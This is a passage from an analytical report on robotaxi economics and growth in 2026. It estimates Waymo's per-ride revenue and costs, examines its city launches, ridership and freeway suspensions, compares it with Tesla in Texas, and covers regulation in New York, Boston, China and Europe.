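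Waymo's average fare has to be worked out from estimates of its revenue. Sacra puts annualized revenue (the current rate multiplied up to a full year) at $284 million at the end of 2025, when Waymo gave about 450,000 paid rides a week. That is about $12 a ride. For February 2026, Sacra estimates $355 million, and Claims Journal (2026) reported about 400,000 rides a week that month, which gives about $17 a ride. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Bloomberg report of more than $350 million in December, which would mean about $15 a ride using Sacra's ride count. Revenue can't have risen by a quarter while rides fell, so at least one of these numbers is wrong, but all three calculations give an average between $12 and $17.

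At 50,000 miles a year and 4.25 miles per ride, one car gives about 6,100 rides a year and takes in $74,000 to $105,000. In the model, an Ojai costs $65,000 a year, which would leave $9,000 to $40,000. A Jaguar costs $80,000, so its result could range from a loss of about $6,000 to a profit of $25,000. BCG writes that most operators keep fares below their operating costs to attract customers. That may be true of Waymo's Jaguars, depending on which revenue estimate is right. Waymo's Ojai probably earns more than it costs in a busy city, before interest, research and the cost of launching there.

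Waymo planned a fivefold expansion just as the cheaper Ojai arrived, which fits the prediction that operators will order many more cars when cars get cheaper. But Waymo also got California's permission to charge for driverless rides in the Ojai in August and borrowed $5 billion in October, so it is unclear whether the lower price led to the expansion.

### Alphabet's $2.05 billion loss

Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of Other Bets, a division that contains several businesses. It describes the division's revenue as coming mainly from "autonomous transportation services and internet services". In the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong, Other Bets had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. People often quote these figures as if they were Waymo's.

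Other Bets' revenue rose only 8% in a year, or about $28 million, while Waymo's rides in California rose 53%. Alphabet doesn't explain the difference, but the 8% is poor evidence that demand for robotaxis is weak. Waymo gave at least 6.5 million rides in the quarter. At $12 to $17 each, those would have brought in about $80 million to $110 million, roughly a quarter of the division's revenue. California's extra rides alone would have added $17 million to $24 million, most of the division's growth. Waymo's rides grew in other states too, so revenue from the division's other businesses probably stayed flat or fell. Waymo may also have earned less per ride than a year earlier, because of discounts or shorter trips.

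The loss is equally hard to interpret. If all of it were Waymo's, it would come to about $315 a ride. Running the cars can't cost nearly that much, since even BCG's highest figure is only about $68 for a 4.25-mile ride. Most of the money must go to research, new cities, and the division's other businesses. Waymo could therefore make a small profit on every ride in San Francisco and still lose billions overall.

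### Break-even in Guangzhou and Wuhan

In late 2025 Pony.ai announced that its newest robotaxis had broken even in Guangzhou, and Baidu made a similar claim for Apollo Go in Wuhan. Both companies were comparing a car's fares with the direct costs of owning and running it, which the industry calls unit economics.

Such claims are plausible because the cars are cheap. Baidu's RT6 costs $28,000 to $30,000, according to Sacra. Over five years at 50,000 miles a year, that is about 12 cents per mile driven, compared with 50 cents for an Ojai. BCG estimates that operating costs in China are 30% to 50% lower than in the West, because technology and service staff are cheaper there. Chinese taxi fares are also low, so a cheap car is more a necessity for a Chinese operator than an advantage over an American one.

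Unit economics normally exclude research, head office and the cost of preparing new cities, which together account for most of a young robotaxi company's spending. Pony.ai was still losing money overall in the third quarter of 2026, although its robotaxi revenue had risen 165% in a year. A company also chooses which city and which cars to report on, so a claim about the newest model in one good city doesn't cover older cars or new markets, where the mapping is recent and few people have the app.

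A car has to stay in service to break even. The breakdown in Wuhan kept Apollo Go's cars there out of service for about four months of 2026, which raises a car's fixed costs per mile for the year by half. Baidu's break-even claim may have been accurate when the company made it but wrong for 2026.

BCG applies a more demanding standard, that a robotaxi operator break even on its operations as a whole, and estimates that this takes 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles, probably across 10 to 15 cities. Pony.ai had 2,768 at the end of September. Waymo would reach BCG's range at the end of 2027 if it meets its target, but it would probably operate in more cities than BCG assumes, so the local costs in each would be spread over fewer cars.

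### Growth ahead of profit

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, about 355 times Sacra's estimate of its annualized revenue that month. A valuation that high reflects expected future profit rather than profit on today's rides. Claims Journal, citing Bloomberg, reported that Alphabet put in $13 billion, so outside investors supplied about $3 billion.

In October Waymo borrowed money for the first time. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, reports that it first sought a little over $3 billion and ended up borrowing $5 billion, at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate. That premium alone costs about $260 million a year, nearly as much as Sacra's estimate of Waymo's annualized revenue at the end of 2025.

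Waymo sought unrated debt, partly because of rising AI costs, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. Octus' *Waymo seeking up to 3b from private lenders to fuel growth* compared the planned loan with earlier ones to software companies that had no operating profit yet. Lenders don't share in a company's growth, so they must expect to be repaid from Waymo's future fares, by its next investors, or by Alphabet.

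Expanding from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 would cost Waymo about $2 billion at $125,000 per Ojai, less than a tenth of the $21 billion it raised in 2026. Even if Waymo accounted for all of Other Bets' loss, $21 billion would cover about two and a half years of it. Waymo's fleet therefore isn't held at 4,000 by a lack of cash to buy cars. For the fleet to grow, the factory has to build the Ojais, depots have to open, and enough people have to want rides.

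Investors are paying for growth ahead of profit. Waymo added Jaguars when it was doubtful at best that each would make money, and it kept adding cars in California in the summer of 2026 even though more of its driving was without passengers. Its expansion therefore seems to depend more on the profit investors expect in several years than on what the next car would earn now.

Expected profit is hard to separate from reliability, though. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Claims Journal that the February investment reflected the company's success in demonstrating that the technology works. If so, investors put in the money because the software had become good enough, and reliability created part of the incentive to expand.

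Waymo's dependence on its backers would become clearer if Alphabet lost patience with it. Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value on 29 October, its worst day since it went public. Analysts blamed the search business, but Hong thought shareholders were also punishing Alphabet for how much it spends. Alphabet can easily afford Waymo for now. It made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the quarter, even after the losses at Other Bets. If it still cut Waymo's funding, and the fleet stopped growing while the software and permits stayed the same, money would be the obvious explanation.

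## What Waymo's city-by-city growth shows

Waymo took three years to go from its first driverless tests in Phoenix to a driverless service that anyone there could use. The same step took at most two months in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. But weekly rides are taking longer to double than they did in 2024, and Waymo will almost certainly miss its target of 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026.

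### The steps of opening a city

Waymo starts in a new city by mapping the streets and testing with specialists at the wheel. Those were the first steps it announced for a German launch in August 2026, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). After testing, Waymo removes the safety driver and opens rides to its employees, then to invited customers, and then to anyone with the app. It usually adds airports and freeways last.

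| Step | What mostly decides how long it takes |
|---|---|
| Mapping | Money, for the cars and staff that drive every street |
| Testing with safety drivers | Reliability on local roads |
| Driverless rides for employees | Reliability, plus a permit in some states |
| Invited riders | Permission in California; elsewhere, cars and depots |
| General public | Money, for enough cars and depots to serve everyone who asks |
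| Airports | Permission from the airport |
| Freeways | Reliability |

The right-hand column is a judgement, and the steps overlap. For instance, a company can lease a depot while it is still testing its cars. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026) gives BCG's estimates for each part. Getting permission to run without a safety driver can take about two years. Setting up charging stations, parking and service staff can take up to two years in the United States. Mapping, fleet testing and the launch take six to 18 months. On these figures, even if the software needed no local testing, companies would still have to wait for permits and depots in many cities.

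Waymo has sometimes been much faster. It announced its Tampa service on 20 November 2025, according to a link in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), and opened it to the public on 1 September 2026, a little over nine months later. Waymo may have done some of the work before the announcement. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in February that the company sometimes gets from mapping to paid service in months, but that places without rules for driverless cars can take longer (Briefly, *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*).

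Waymo has opened cities at different times even when it announced them together. It named New Orleans and Minneapolis on the same day as Tampa, but neither was on Herger's list of open cities in September. It also announced San Diego, Detroit and Las Vegas as a group, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. San Diego opened in September and Las Vegas had rides by mid-November, but Detroit was not on the September list. Waymo had the same software and funding in all six cities, so either local conditions affected the timing or the company had too few cars and staff to open them all at once. Winter weather could explain Detroit and Minneapolis, but hardly New Orleans.

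### From three years to two months

The easiest interval to compare across cities is the time between the first drives without a safety driver and the day anyone could order a ride. Waymo announced most of these dates at the time.

| City | First drives without a safety driver | Open to everyone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2017 | October 2020 | 36 months |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 months |
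| Los Angeles | early 2023 | November 2024 | about 21 months |
| Austin | March 2024 | March 2025 | 12 months |
| Denver | July 2026 at the earliest | September 2026 | 2 months at most |
| San Diego | July 2026 at the earliest | September 2026 | 2 months at most |
| Tampa | July 2026 at the earliest | September 2026 | 2 months at most |

Waiting for permits explains some of the longer delays. In San Francisco, Waymo spent about eight of the 27 months waiting for California to let it charge for driverless rides. It needed no comparable permit in Phoenix, so reliability probably accounts for most of the three-year wait there.

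The trend is strong evidence that software trained in one city works in the next. If Waymo had needed to redevelop its software for each city, the interval would not have shrunk by more than 90%. The company's accumulated safety record must also have helped, since managers no longer had to wait for local crash data before offering rides to the public.

Waymo took nine months to open in Tampa, and its cars drove without safety drivers for at most two of them. The other seven or more went on mapping, supervised testing and setting up depots, though Waymo hasn't said how long each took. Even if better software had eliminated the driverless stage, Tampa would have opened at most two months sooner.

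Opening a city also adds few cars at first. In February 2026, Waymo was carrying riders in six metropolitan areas (Waymo, 2026). It had opened eight more by September, but the original six still had about 3,300 of at least 3,800 cars, according to the Bloomberg figures that Herger reproduces.

| Area | Cars, September 2026 | Service area in square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
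| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 |

Waymo had been carrying riders in Dallas and Houston for about half a year by then. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that operators add 250 to 300 cars a year in a city after opening there. Waymo has exceeded that in its best markets, San Francisco and Los Angeles, adding roughly 350 to 400 a year since California allowed paid driverless rides there. Houston was growing far more slowly.

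Expanding across a city takes even longer. Hagenmaier and colleagues expect an operator in a typical American city to need at least three years to cover a third of its target area, and six to ten years to cover 80%. Their summary contradicts this by giving four to six years for the whole area, so none of these estimates deserves much confidence. Waymo added 250 square miles in one week of October, which suggests that an established operator can now expand faster than any of them imply.

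### Half a million rides a week

Nobody seems to have published a weekly count for 2023, but California's records give an upper limit. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that passengers travelled less than half a million miles a month in the state's driverless taxis until the middle of 2024. At about four miles a ride, that is under 30,000 rides a week, and Cruise provided some of those in 2023.

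Waymo announced 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 100,000 in August. Later figures come from Sacra, Waymo, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

| Date | Weekly paid rides | Time taken to double |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months |
| Early 2025 | 200,000 | about 6 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | |
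| February 2026 | over 400,000 | about 12 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | "more than half a million" | |

The December figure is Sacra's estimate and the February figure is Waymo's own, so the apparent drop between them is probably just Waymo rounding down.

The time Waymo's rides took to double rose from three months to nearly a year, but each doubling also added more rides than the last. Growing from 50,000 to 100,000 rides took a few hundred cars, while growing from 250,000 to 500,000 took well over a thousand, plus the depots to charge them. Slower percentage growth is therefore normal for a service that depends on physical equipment, and doesn't by itself show that demand is running out.

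Waymo's official ride count has hardly changed since March. In November a spokesperson still put it at more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Alphabet gave no weekly figure with its July or October results, according to FutureSearch, an AI forecasting service. Rides have probably increased somewhat since March, but companies like to announce round numbers, so eight months without a new one suggests slow growth. FutureSearch estimates that Waymo drove 6 million driverless miles a week in late November, up from 3.9 million in the second quarter, and guesses that Waymo now gives 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week.

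California's filings allow a rough check on that guess. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, using roughly 2,100 of its 3,800 cars. If its cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was about 650,000 rides a week. If they were half as busy, which is plausible in cities where service had just started, it was about 500,000. National ridership could therefore have grown by anywhere from zero to 30% since March.

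Herger estimates a much higher total, about 4 million rides a month or more than 900,000 a week. This assumes 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. All of California had only about 1.3 million a month in July and August, so the 1.4 million is more likely a statewide number, and the national estimate is too high.

### The million-ride target

Mawakana said in 2025 to expect a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and Waymo repeated the target in February. Even if Waymo began the last three months of the year at 650,000 rides a week, it would have to grow by more than half in those months to reach the target. It also lost freeway service again during that period. FutureSearch gives a one in ten chance that Alphabet will report more than 880,000 weekly rides early in 2027.

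The target depended heavily on the number of cars. Waymo also planned to have 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would give almost exactly a million rides a week at about 18 rides a day per car. The actual fleet is a little over half that size. It grew by about 120 cars a month, from 3,871 in a June recall, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026), to 4,488 in the November recalls. With 4,488 cars, each would have to give 32 rides a day to reach a million a week.

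Waymo had enough cash to buy the missing cars, so it must have been short of factory output, depot space or riders. Ridership in California fell while the fleet was growing, which is some evidence that Waymo was short of riders there.

### A summer without freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 21 May 2026 it stopped them everywhere, after its cars had driven into closed construction lanes. By then the rides were available in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). They resumed first in Phoenix, on 29 July, with California to follow "soon" (Engadget, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

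Hubbard gives California's ridership before, during and after the pause.

| Period in 2026 | Rides a week in California | Freeway rides in California |
|---|---|---|
| April | 330,400 | yes |
| June | about 315,000 | none |
| July and August | about 288,000 | none at first, then returning gradually |
| September | about 357,000 | returning gradually |

The timing only partly supports the idea that California riders left because a reliability problem halted freeway rides, and came back when those rides resumed. The pause can more easily explain the 5% fall in ridership from April to June than the 9% fall from June to the July–August average. California had no freeway rides in either June or July, so the pause could have caused the later fall only if riders were slow to notice that their trips took longer.

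Trip lengths also count against the freeway explanation. Losing the freeways should have discouraged long trips, but the average ride was longer in the third quarter than in the second, even though the freeways were closed for much of the third. Hubbard suggests that a larger service area and airport trips may have raised the average.

A seasonal dip is at least as likely. Students are away in July and August, and many office workers take holidays. California's ridership was also weak in the summer of 2025. Matthew Raifman, whose earlier analysis Hubbard cites, blamed that on protests in Los Angeles, but a second weak summer makes the season a more likely cause.

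A shortage of cars did not drive riders away, since most of Waymo's extra driving in California that quarter was without passengers. Ridership then rose 24% in September. The national fleet took five months to grow 16%, so most of the new September riders must have travelled in cars Waymo already had. Another hundred cars in California would therefore have added few rides in July and August. The software could drive the city streets and the state allowed Waymo to charge fares, but too few people wanted a ride at the price, speed and routes Waymo offered.

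That favours the economic explanation for those two months, though limited reliability may have caused some of the weak demand. Someone crossing Los Angeles has little reason to choose a robotaxi that must take surface streets when an Uber can use the freeway. If many riders chose Uber for that reason, better software would have brought them back without any change in fares.

September's jump is harder to interpret because freeways were returning, the holidays had ended, and California had approved a much larger service area in mid-August. Any of the three could have caused it. The gain was also smaller than it looks, since 357,000 is only 8% above April's figure.

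The filings leave out the data that would settle this. Waiting times would help most, because a two-minute wait in August would mean Waymo was short of riders, while a 20-minute wait would mean its cars were in the wrong places. Fares would show whether Waymo had raised prices. Rides by neighbourhood would show whether trips that normally use a freeway fell more than short ones, but those figures are blacked out in the published filing. A comparison with Phoenix, where freeway service resumed first, might separate the effect of freeways from that of the season, though Phoenix's heat makes its seasonal pattern different from San Francisco's.

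### The second freeway suspension

California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November after more of the company's cars drove into closed lanes, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

Waymo also suspended freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order didn't apply. Unreliable driving around construction zones, rather than a lack of permission, can explain those suspensions. In California, the ban could now outlast the fault, because the state won't lift it until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so its freeway driving is back at the second step of opening a city.

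The suspension of freeway rides hurts Waymo's expansion less than the headlines suggest. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that these rides had reached only five of the company's 13 operating areas. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa without them. Freeway rides matter more in spread-out cities and for airport trips, so Waymo may find it harder to fill its cars in Los Angeles than to open another small downtown service.

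California's figures for the last quarter of 2026 will provide a second test, unaffected by the summer holidays. If ridership falls sharply from October to December, freeways probably matter more than the summer figures suggested. But Thanksgiving, Christmas and the Bay Area storms that interrupted service from 23 to 25 November will complicate the comparison.

### What 350,000 robotaxis would require

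Hagenmaier and colleagues expect about 350,000 robotaxis in the United States by 2035. From about 3,500 in the middle of 2026, that is a hundredfold rise in nine years. The doubling time follows from

*doubling time = months available ÷ log₂(final number ÷ starting number)*

A hundredfold rise over 108 months is 6.64 doublings, or one doubling about every 16 months. Dividing the number of months by the number of doublings also gives Waymo's actual pace and the pace it has promised.

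| Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to mid-2035, BCG's forecast | 3,500 to 350,000 | 16 months |
| June to November 2026, Waymo's actual fleet | 3,871 to 4,488 | 23 months |
| November 2026 to December 2027, Waymo's plan | 4,488 to 20,000 | 6 months |
| December 2027 to December 2035, the rest of the way | 20,000 to 350,000 | 23 months |

If Waymo's fleet kept doubling every 23 months, its pace in late 2026, 3,500 cars would become about 86,000 in nine years, a quarter of the 350,000 forecast. If Waymo carries out its plan for 2027, the same pace afterwards would be enough to reach the forecast. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the next 13 months, when Waymo would have to add about 1,200 cars a month instead of 120. Waymo doesn't have to reach 350,000 alone, because Tesla, Zoox and others will contribute cars too.

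The forecast is also much higher than the article's own estimate of growth within a city would suggest. At 275 cars a year, an operator would have about 2,500 in a city after nine years. Reaching 350,000 would take 140 such fleets, all starting now. The forecast therefore depends on expansion speeding up, which Hagenmaier and colleagues expect to happen as the technology improves.

Building the cars looks feasible. If the fleet doubled every 16 months, operators would add about 140,000 cars in the final year, a small number for the American car industry. At 50,000 miles per car, the full fleet of 350,000 would drive about 17.5 billion miles a year, roughly half a percent of American driving. Operators would need far more riders than they have today, though. BCG's survey found that only 30% to 35% of American and European consumers were willing to use a robotaxi, but BCG expects about 60%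 of American consumers to be willing by around 2030.

As the fleet grows, reliability would have to improve just to keep the number of incidents steady. Rivers reported that Waymo's cars had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, and California banned them from freeways even though nobody was hurt. A fleet a hundred times larger, making mistakes at the same rate, would have about 1,100 in 40 days. To hold the number at 11, the cars would have to make such mistakes a hundred times less often, which is two more nines of reliability. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers as they expand. Waymo's present 82% reduction in injury crashes is less than one order of magnitude.

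## Comparing places and companies under different conditions

On 28 May 2026, Texas published its first count of the driverless vehicles that companies run in the state. Waymo had 577 and Tesla had 42, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Both companies operated under the same state law and could afford more cars, so neither the law nor a lack of money explains the gap.

### Tesla and Waymo in Texas

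Until that month, Texas had required only that driverless cars carry cameras and insurance and be able to obey traffic law. The new rules also require operators to disclose their fleets and give guidance to first responders. Companies still make the main judgement themselves, by declaring their own cars to be level 4. Tesla did so after classifying its cars as level 2, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026).

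Elon Musk had promised far more than 42 cars. In 2019 he forecast more than a million robotaxis as early as 2020, according to Glover's *Tesla Robotaxis*. He later said the service would reach half the American population by the end of 2025, according to The Standard, and that Austin alone would have 500 cars by then. In April 2025 he was confident that "millions of Teslas" would be driving themselves in the second half of 2026, according to The Star's *Musk sounds cautious tone on robotaxis amid slower-than-expected rollout* (2026).

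Tesla started in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a safety monitor, and began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In mid-February it had seven driverless cars there, according to Kothari's *Tesla Begins Cybercab Production. Now Comes The Hard Part*. Growth sped up sharply after the summer. On 10 November, Tesla had more robotaxis on the Texas register than Waymo for the first time, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla Overtakes Waymo In Texas Robotaxi Fleet Size* (2026). A week later it added 200 Cybercabs in one day, according to 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

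| Date in 2026 | Tesla vehicles registered in Texas | Waymo vehicles registered in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 42 | 577 |
| Mid-June | 69 | |
| 10 November | 1,302 | 1,297 |
| 17 November | 1,507 | 1,321 |

A registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. By late November Tesla had 1,107 Cybercabs on the list, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). The gap is less concerning because Tesla had registered nearly half of the 1,107 in the previous two weeks. Before then the list had only 573, which is close to the number riders had logged. In September Waymo had only about 150 cars in Dallas and Houston combined, so many of its 1,321 registered cars were either in Austin and San Antonio or not yet in service.

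Miles driven are a better guide. According to James, Tesla's total driverless miles rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million on 3 September, or about 100,000 a week. A Waymo car drives a little over 1,000 miles a week, so Tesla was matching the mileage of fewer than 100 Waymo cars. By mid-October, Tesla's best week had reached 558,000 miles, matching about 530 Waymo cars. Its mileage had been doubling roughly once a month.

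In July, an analyst asked what the "roadblock" to more cars was. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied that growth in miles was "literally exponential" but still in its early part, according to CTV News. His description proved correct over the next three months.

Musk's claim in October that Tesla had beaten Waymo in Austin was weaker. Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles there in the week to 18 October, but Lambert notes that Musk compared this with Waymo's weekly average from April to June, which was 406,000 miles. Waymo may well have been driving more per week by October.

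The ten million "autonomous" miles that Tesla announced on 2 December may include supervised driving. Tesla had driven roughly three million driverless miles by mid-October. To reach ten million driverless miles by the announcement, it would have needed to average over a million a week, almost twice its best week, which is possible at its recent pace of growth.

### What held Tesla back

State permission can't explain why Tesla had so few cars in Texas in June, because Texas didn't cap the fleet. A Model Y with a steering wheel also needed no federal exemption, and the dispute over whether the Cybercab meets federal standards began only in September. Axios nevertheless blamed regulatory restrictions in June for slowing Musk's plans.

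A shortage of riders can't explain it either. Electrek described checks of the app in which the wait exceeded 15 minutes about half the time and no car was available 27% of the time. City officials said Tesla had about 50 cars in Austin then, while Waymo had more than 250. Tesla could easily have built more, since the Model Y is one of the world's best-selling cars.

The remaining explanation is reliability, which Musk gave in April. He said that "the limiting factor for expansion is really rigorous validation" and that Tesla did not want a single accident or injury, according to EVwire's transcript. He also said it made little sense to deploy widely before a software update that would improve safety. Tesla's explanations have varied. In January 2025, Musk said that only regulation would limit driverless Teslas, "not technical capability", and in October 2026 Elluswamy again put approvals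 first. The April explanation is more believable because a company gains less from blaming its own testing than from blaming a regulator.

The strongest evidence is that Tesla's Texas fleet then grew, between June and November, from 69 cars to 729 Model Ys plus the Cybercabs. Tesla could have built and registered those Model Ys at any time, and the state had not loosened its law. Either the software or how much risk Tesla was willing to take with it must have changed.

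Crash reports are slight evidence that Tesla's software improved. Before Tesla removed the monitors, its Austin cars had one crash about every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the company, counts 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles up to the end of September. Nine of them happened between May and July, and 15 in August and September. Mileage grew faster than crashes, so the driverless cars went from about one crash every 50,000 miles up to the end of July to about one every 100,000 miles afterwards. The post nevertheless treats the rise in crashes as a decline in safety. With so few crashes, luck could account for much of the improvement in the rate.

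These reports also give context for Tesla's July claim of "zero notable incidents", which Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By the end of that month, the company's driverless cars had been in nine crashes, though it may be that none was serious enough to count as notable.

Comparing Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's is harder. Tesla has filed 12 crash reports per million miles. Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 since 2021, or roughly eight to ten per million miles. But many of those reports date from years when operators had to report even small scrapes, so Tesla's crash rate probably exceeds Waymo's by more than these figures show.

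Tesla also relies on remote drivers, which its rivals apparently don't. In a March letter to federal investigators, the company acknowledged that remote staff can take control of a car moving at under two miles an hour and drive it at up to ten, according to Glover. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote driver was in control, and in four of them the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. None of the reports from Waymo and Zoox mentions a remote driver. Waymo explains the difference by calling the gradual improvement of driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", a peak that hides a higher one behind it, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Waymo obviously benefits from saying so, and what happened at Tesla in the autumn makes the argument less convincing than it was in August.

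The Texas comparison covers only two companies, and they differ in much more than reliability. Waymo began years earlier and uses lidar. Comparing Tesla's own service in two places is a cleaner test, because Musk says it runs the same software in Texas and the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla's cars drive themselves in Austin, but each one in the Bay Area has a person at the wheel because the company lacks the California permits it needs. The missing permits have probably been the main obstacle to removing those drivers since early 2026. This is uncertain because Tesla would have to convince California's agencies that its cars were safe, and it had only a limited record until the autumn.

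The limit on Tesla's deployment in Texas may be changing. Tesla has begun offering Cybercabs to selected private buyers for $29,990, about a quarter of the estimated cost of an Ojai, and plans a factory in Berlin that could make up to a million a year from 2029. If its software works well enough, Tesla will soon have enough cheap cars to test how much demand there is for rides in Texas.

### New York and Boston

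A robotaxi company should want New York more than any other market. Taxis and app drivers there provide well over 600,000 rides a day, about as many as Waymo provides nationwide in a week. But no company is allowed to sell driverless rides in the city.

The obstacle in New York is a state law that requires a licensed person behind the wheel, even during tests. In August 2025 the city gave Waymo a permit to test up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn under that requirement. Tesla was hiring people to drive around Queens and record video to train its software. Glover noted that lawmakers would have to change the law before either company could launch a driverless pilot.

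In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services in New York State outside New York City. Taxi drivers' and transport workers' unions opposed the plan, and she withdrew it the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. A proposal that included Manhattan would presumably be even harder to pass.

Massachusetts has no law that clearly allows driverless taxis, and Waymo has said it needs one before it can carry passengers in Boston. The company mapped Boston's streets in 2025 using human drivers. City councillors responded by proposing to study the effect on jobs and require a human safety operator in every car. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, campaigned for that requirement. A robotaxi with a paid operator aboard saves nothing on labour, so the rule would have removed the business case without banning the cars.

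Lack of legal permission is plainly what limits robotaxis in both cities for now. It is less clear how many would appear if the laws changed. Waymo's safety record includes hardly any driving in snow, and both cities have harsher winters than most places where it operates. Depots would be expensive in Manhattan, and Waymo took nine months to open even in Tampa, an easier city with no such ban.

The bans may also have less effect on the national total than on where the cars go. If Waymo is short of cars, it would have to send fewer to Denver or Houston to supply New York. If it is short of riders, as it seems to have been in California in the summer of 2026, it could move cars that now drive around empty to New York. In that case, the ban reduces Waymo's revenue as well as its territory.

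### China and the companies it exports

Chinese robotaxi companies have had more government help than American ones. Chinese cities set aside demonstration zones and issue permits in stages, usually starting with a safety driver aboard and ending with paid driverless rides. In Beijing's southern suburbs, the authorities also fitted junctions with sensors that send data to the cars.

China is somewhat ahead of the United States in the number of self-driving cars but probably behind in how much they are used. It should be far ahead if official support were the main thing that American companies lacked. Pony.ai and WeRide together had over 5,000 cars in the autumn of 2026, more than Waymo's 4,000, even without counting Baidu's Apollo Go. Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides for Apollo Go in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, when Waymo was giving several hundred thousand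 a week. A year later, with the service in Wuhan mostly shut, Apollo Go's cars drove less in total than Waymo's did in California alone.

Low wages are a likely reason. Suppose a Chinese taxi driver costs a quarter as much per mile as an American one. Removing the driver then saves about 35 cents a mile instead of $1.39. The Chinese car is cheaper, at about 12 cents per mile driven against 50 for an Ojai, but that offsets only 38 cents of the $1.04 difference in savings. A Chinese operator therefore has less to gain from each additional car. This fits the companies' results, since they have claimed to break even only on particular cars in particular cities.

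Officials can also withdraw support quickly. After the breakdown in Wuhan, China suspended new robotaxi authorisations until July. The suspension is hard to use as a test of whether permission limits deployment, because Pony.ai almost tripled its fleet over a period that included it, from fewer than 1,000 robotaxis in November 2025 to 2,768 at the end of September 2026. The company may have been deploying cars that officials had already approved, or preparing others for when approvals resumed. The suspension probably delayed expansion into new cities and zones more than it delayed the building of cars.

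The suspension gives a company good reason to seek customers elsewhere, and higher fares abroad are an even stronger reason. According to Axios, all three big Chinese operators sell rides abroad, from Europe to the Gulf, through partnerships with ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Grab. These partners already have riders, so a newcomer doesn't have to build up its own app. The Chinese companies have grown fastest in the Gulf, where governments wanted the cars, streets are wide and snow is not a problem. Because the Gulf offered permission, easy driving conditions and high fares at the same time, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the growth there.

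European rules slow deployment. The European Union's 2022 rules limited approvals of fully automated vehicles to 1,500 of each type a year. Germany has had a law for driverless services since 2021, but a company needs approval for both the vehicle and its operating area. Britain passed its law in 2024 and planned to bring it fully into force in 2027, with pilot services allowed earlier. Musk called Europe a "layer cake of regulations and bureaucracy", according to Glover, and he had planned to expand there from May 2026. The rules have not deterred Waymo, Apollo Go and WeRide, which are all preparing European services.

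The United States is closed to the Chinese companies. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned Chinese driving software in connected cars starting with the 2027 model year, on national security grounds. American rules also kept Tesla from training its software in China, so it used internet videos of Chinese streets to teach the software local signs and bus lanes. These restrictions prevent anyone from comparing Waymo and Apollo Go on the same streets, which would be the best way to separate the quality of their software from the advantages of their home markets.

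### Driverless trucks

If savings per vehicle set the pace of deployment, driverless trucks should have come before robotaxis. A long-haul driver in the United States costs roughly a dollar a mile and may drive only 11 hours in a shift. If a driverless truck covered 200,000 miles a year, twice as many as a truck with a driver, it would save about $200,000 a year in wages. A robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year would save about $70,000. Trucks also spend most of their time on motorways, where there are no pedestrians or school buses.

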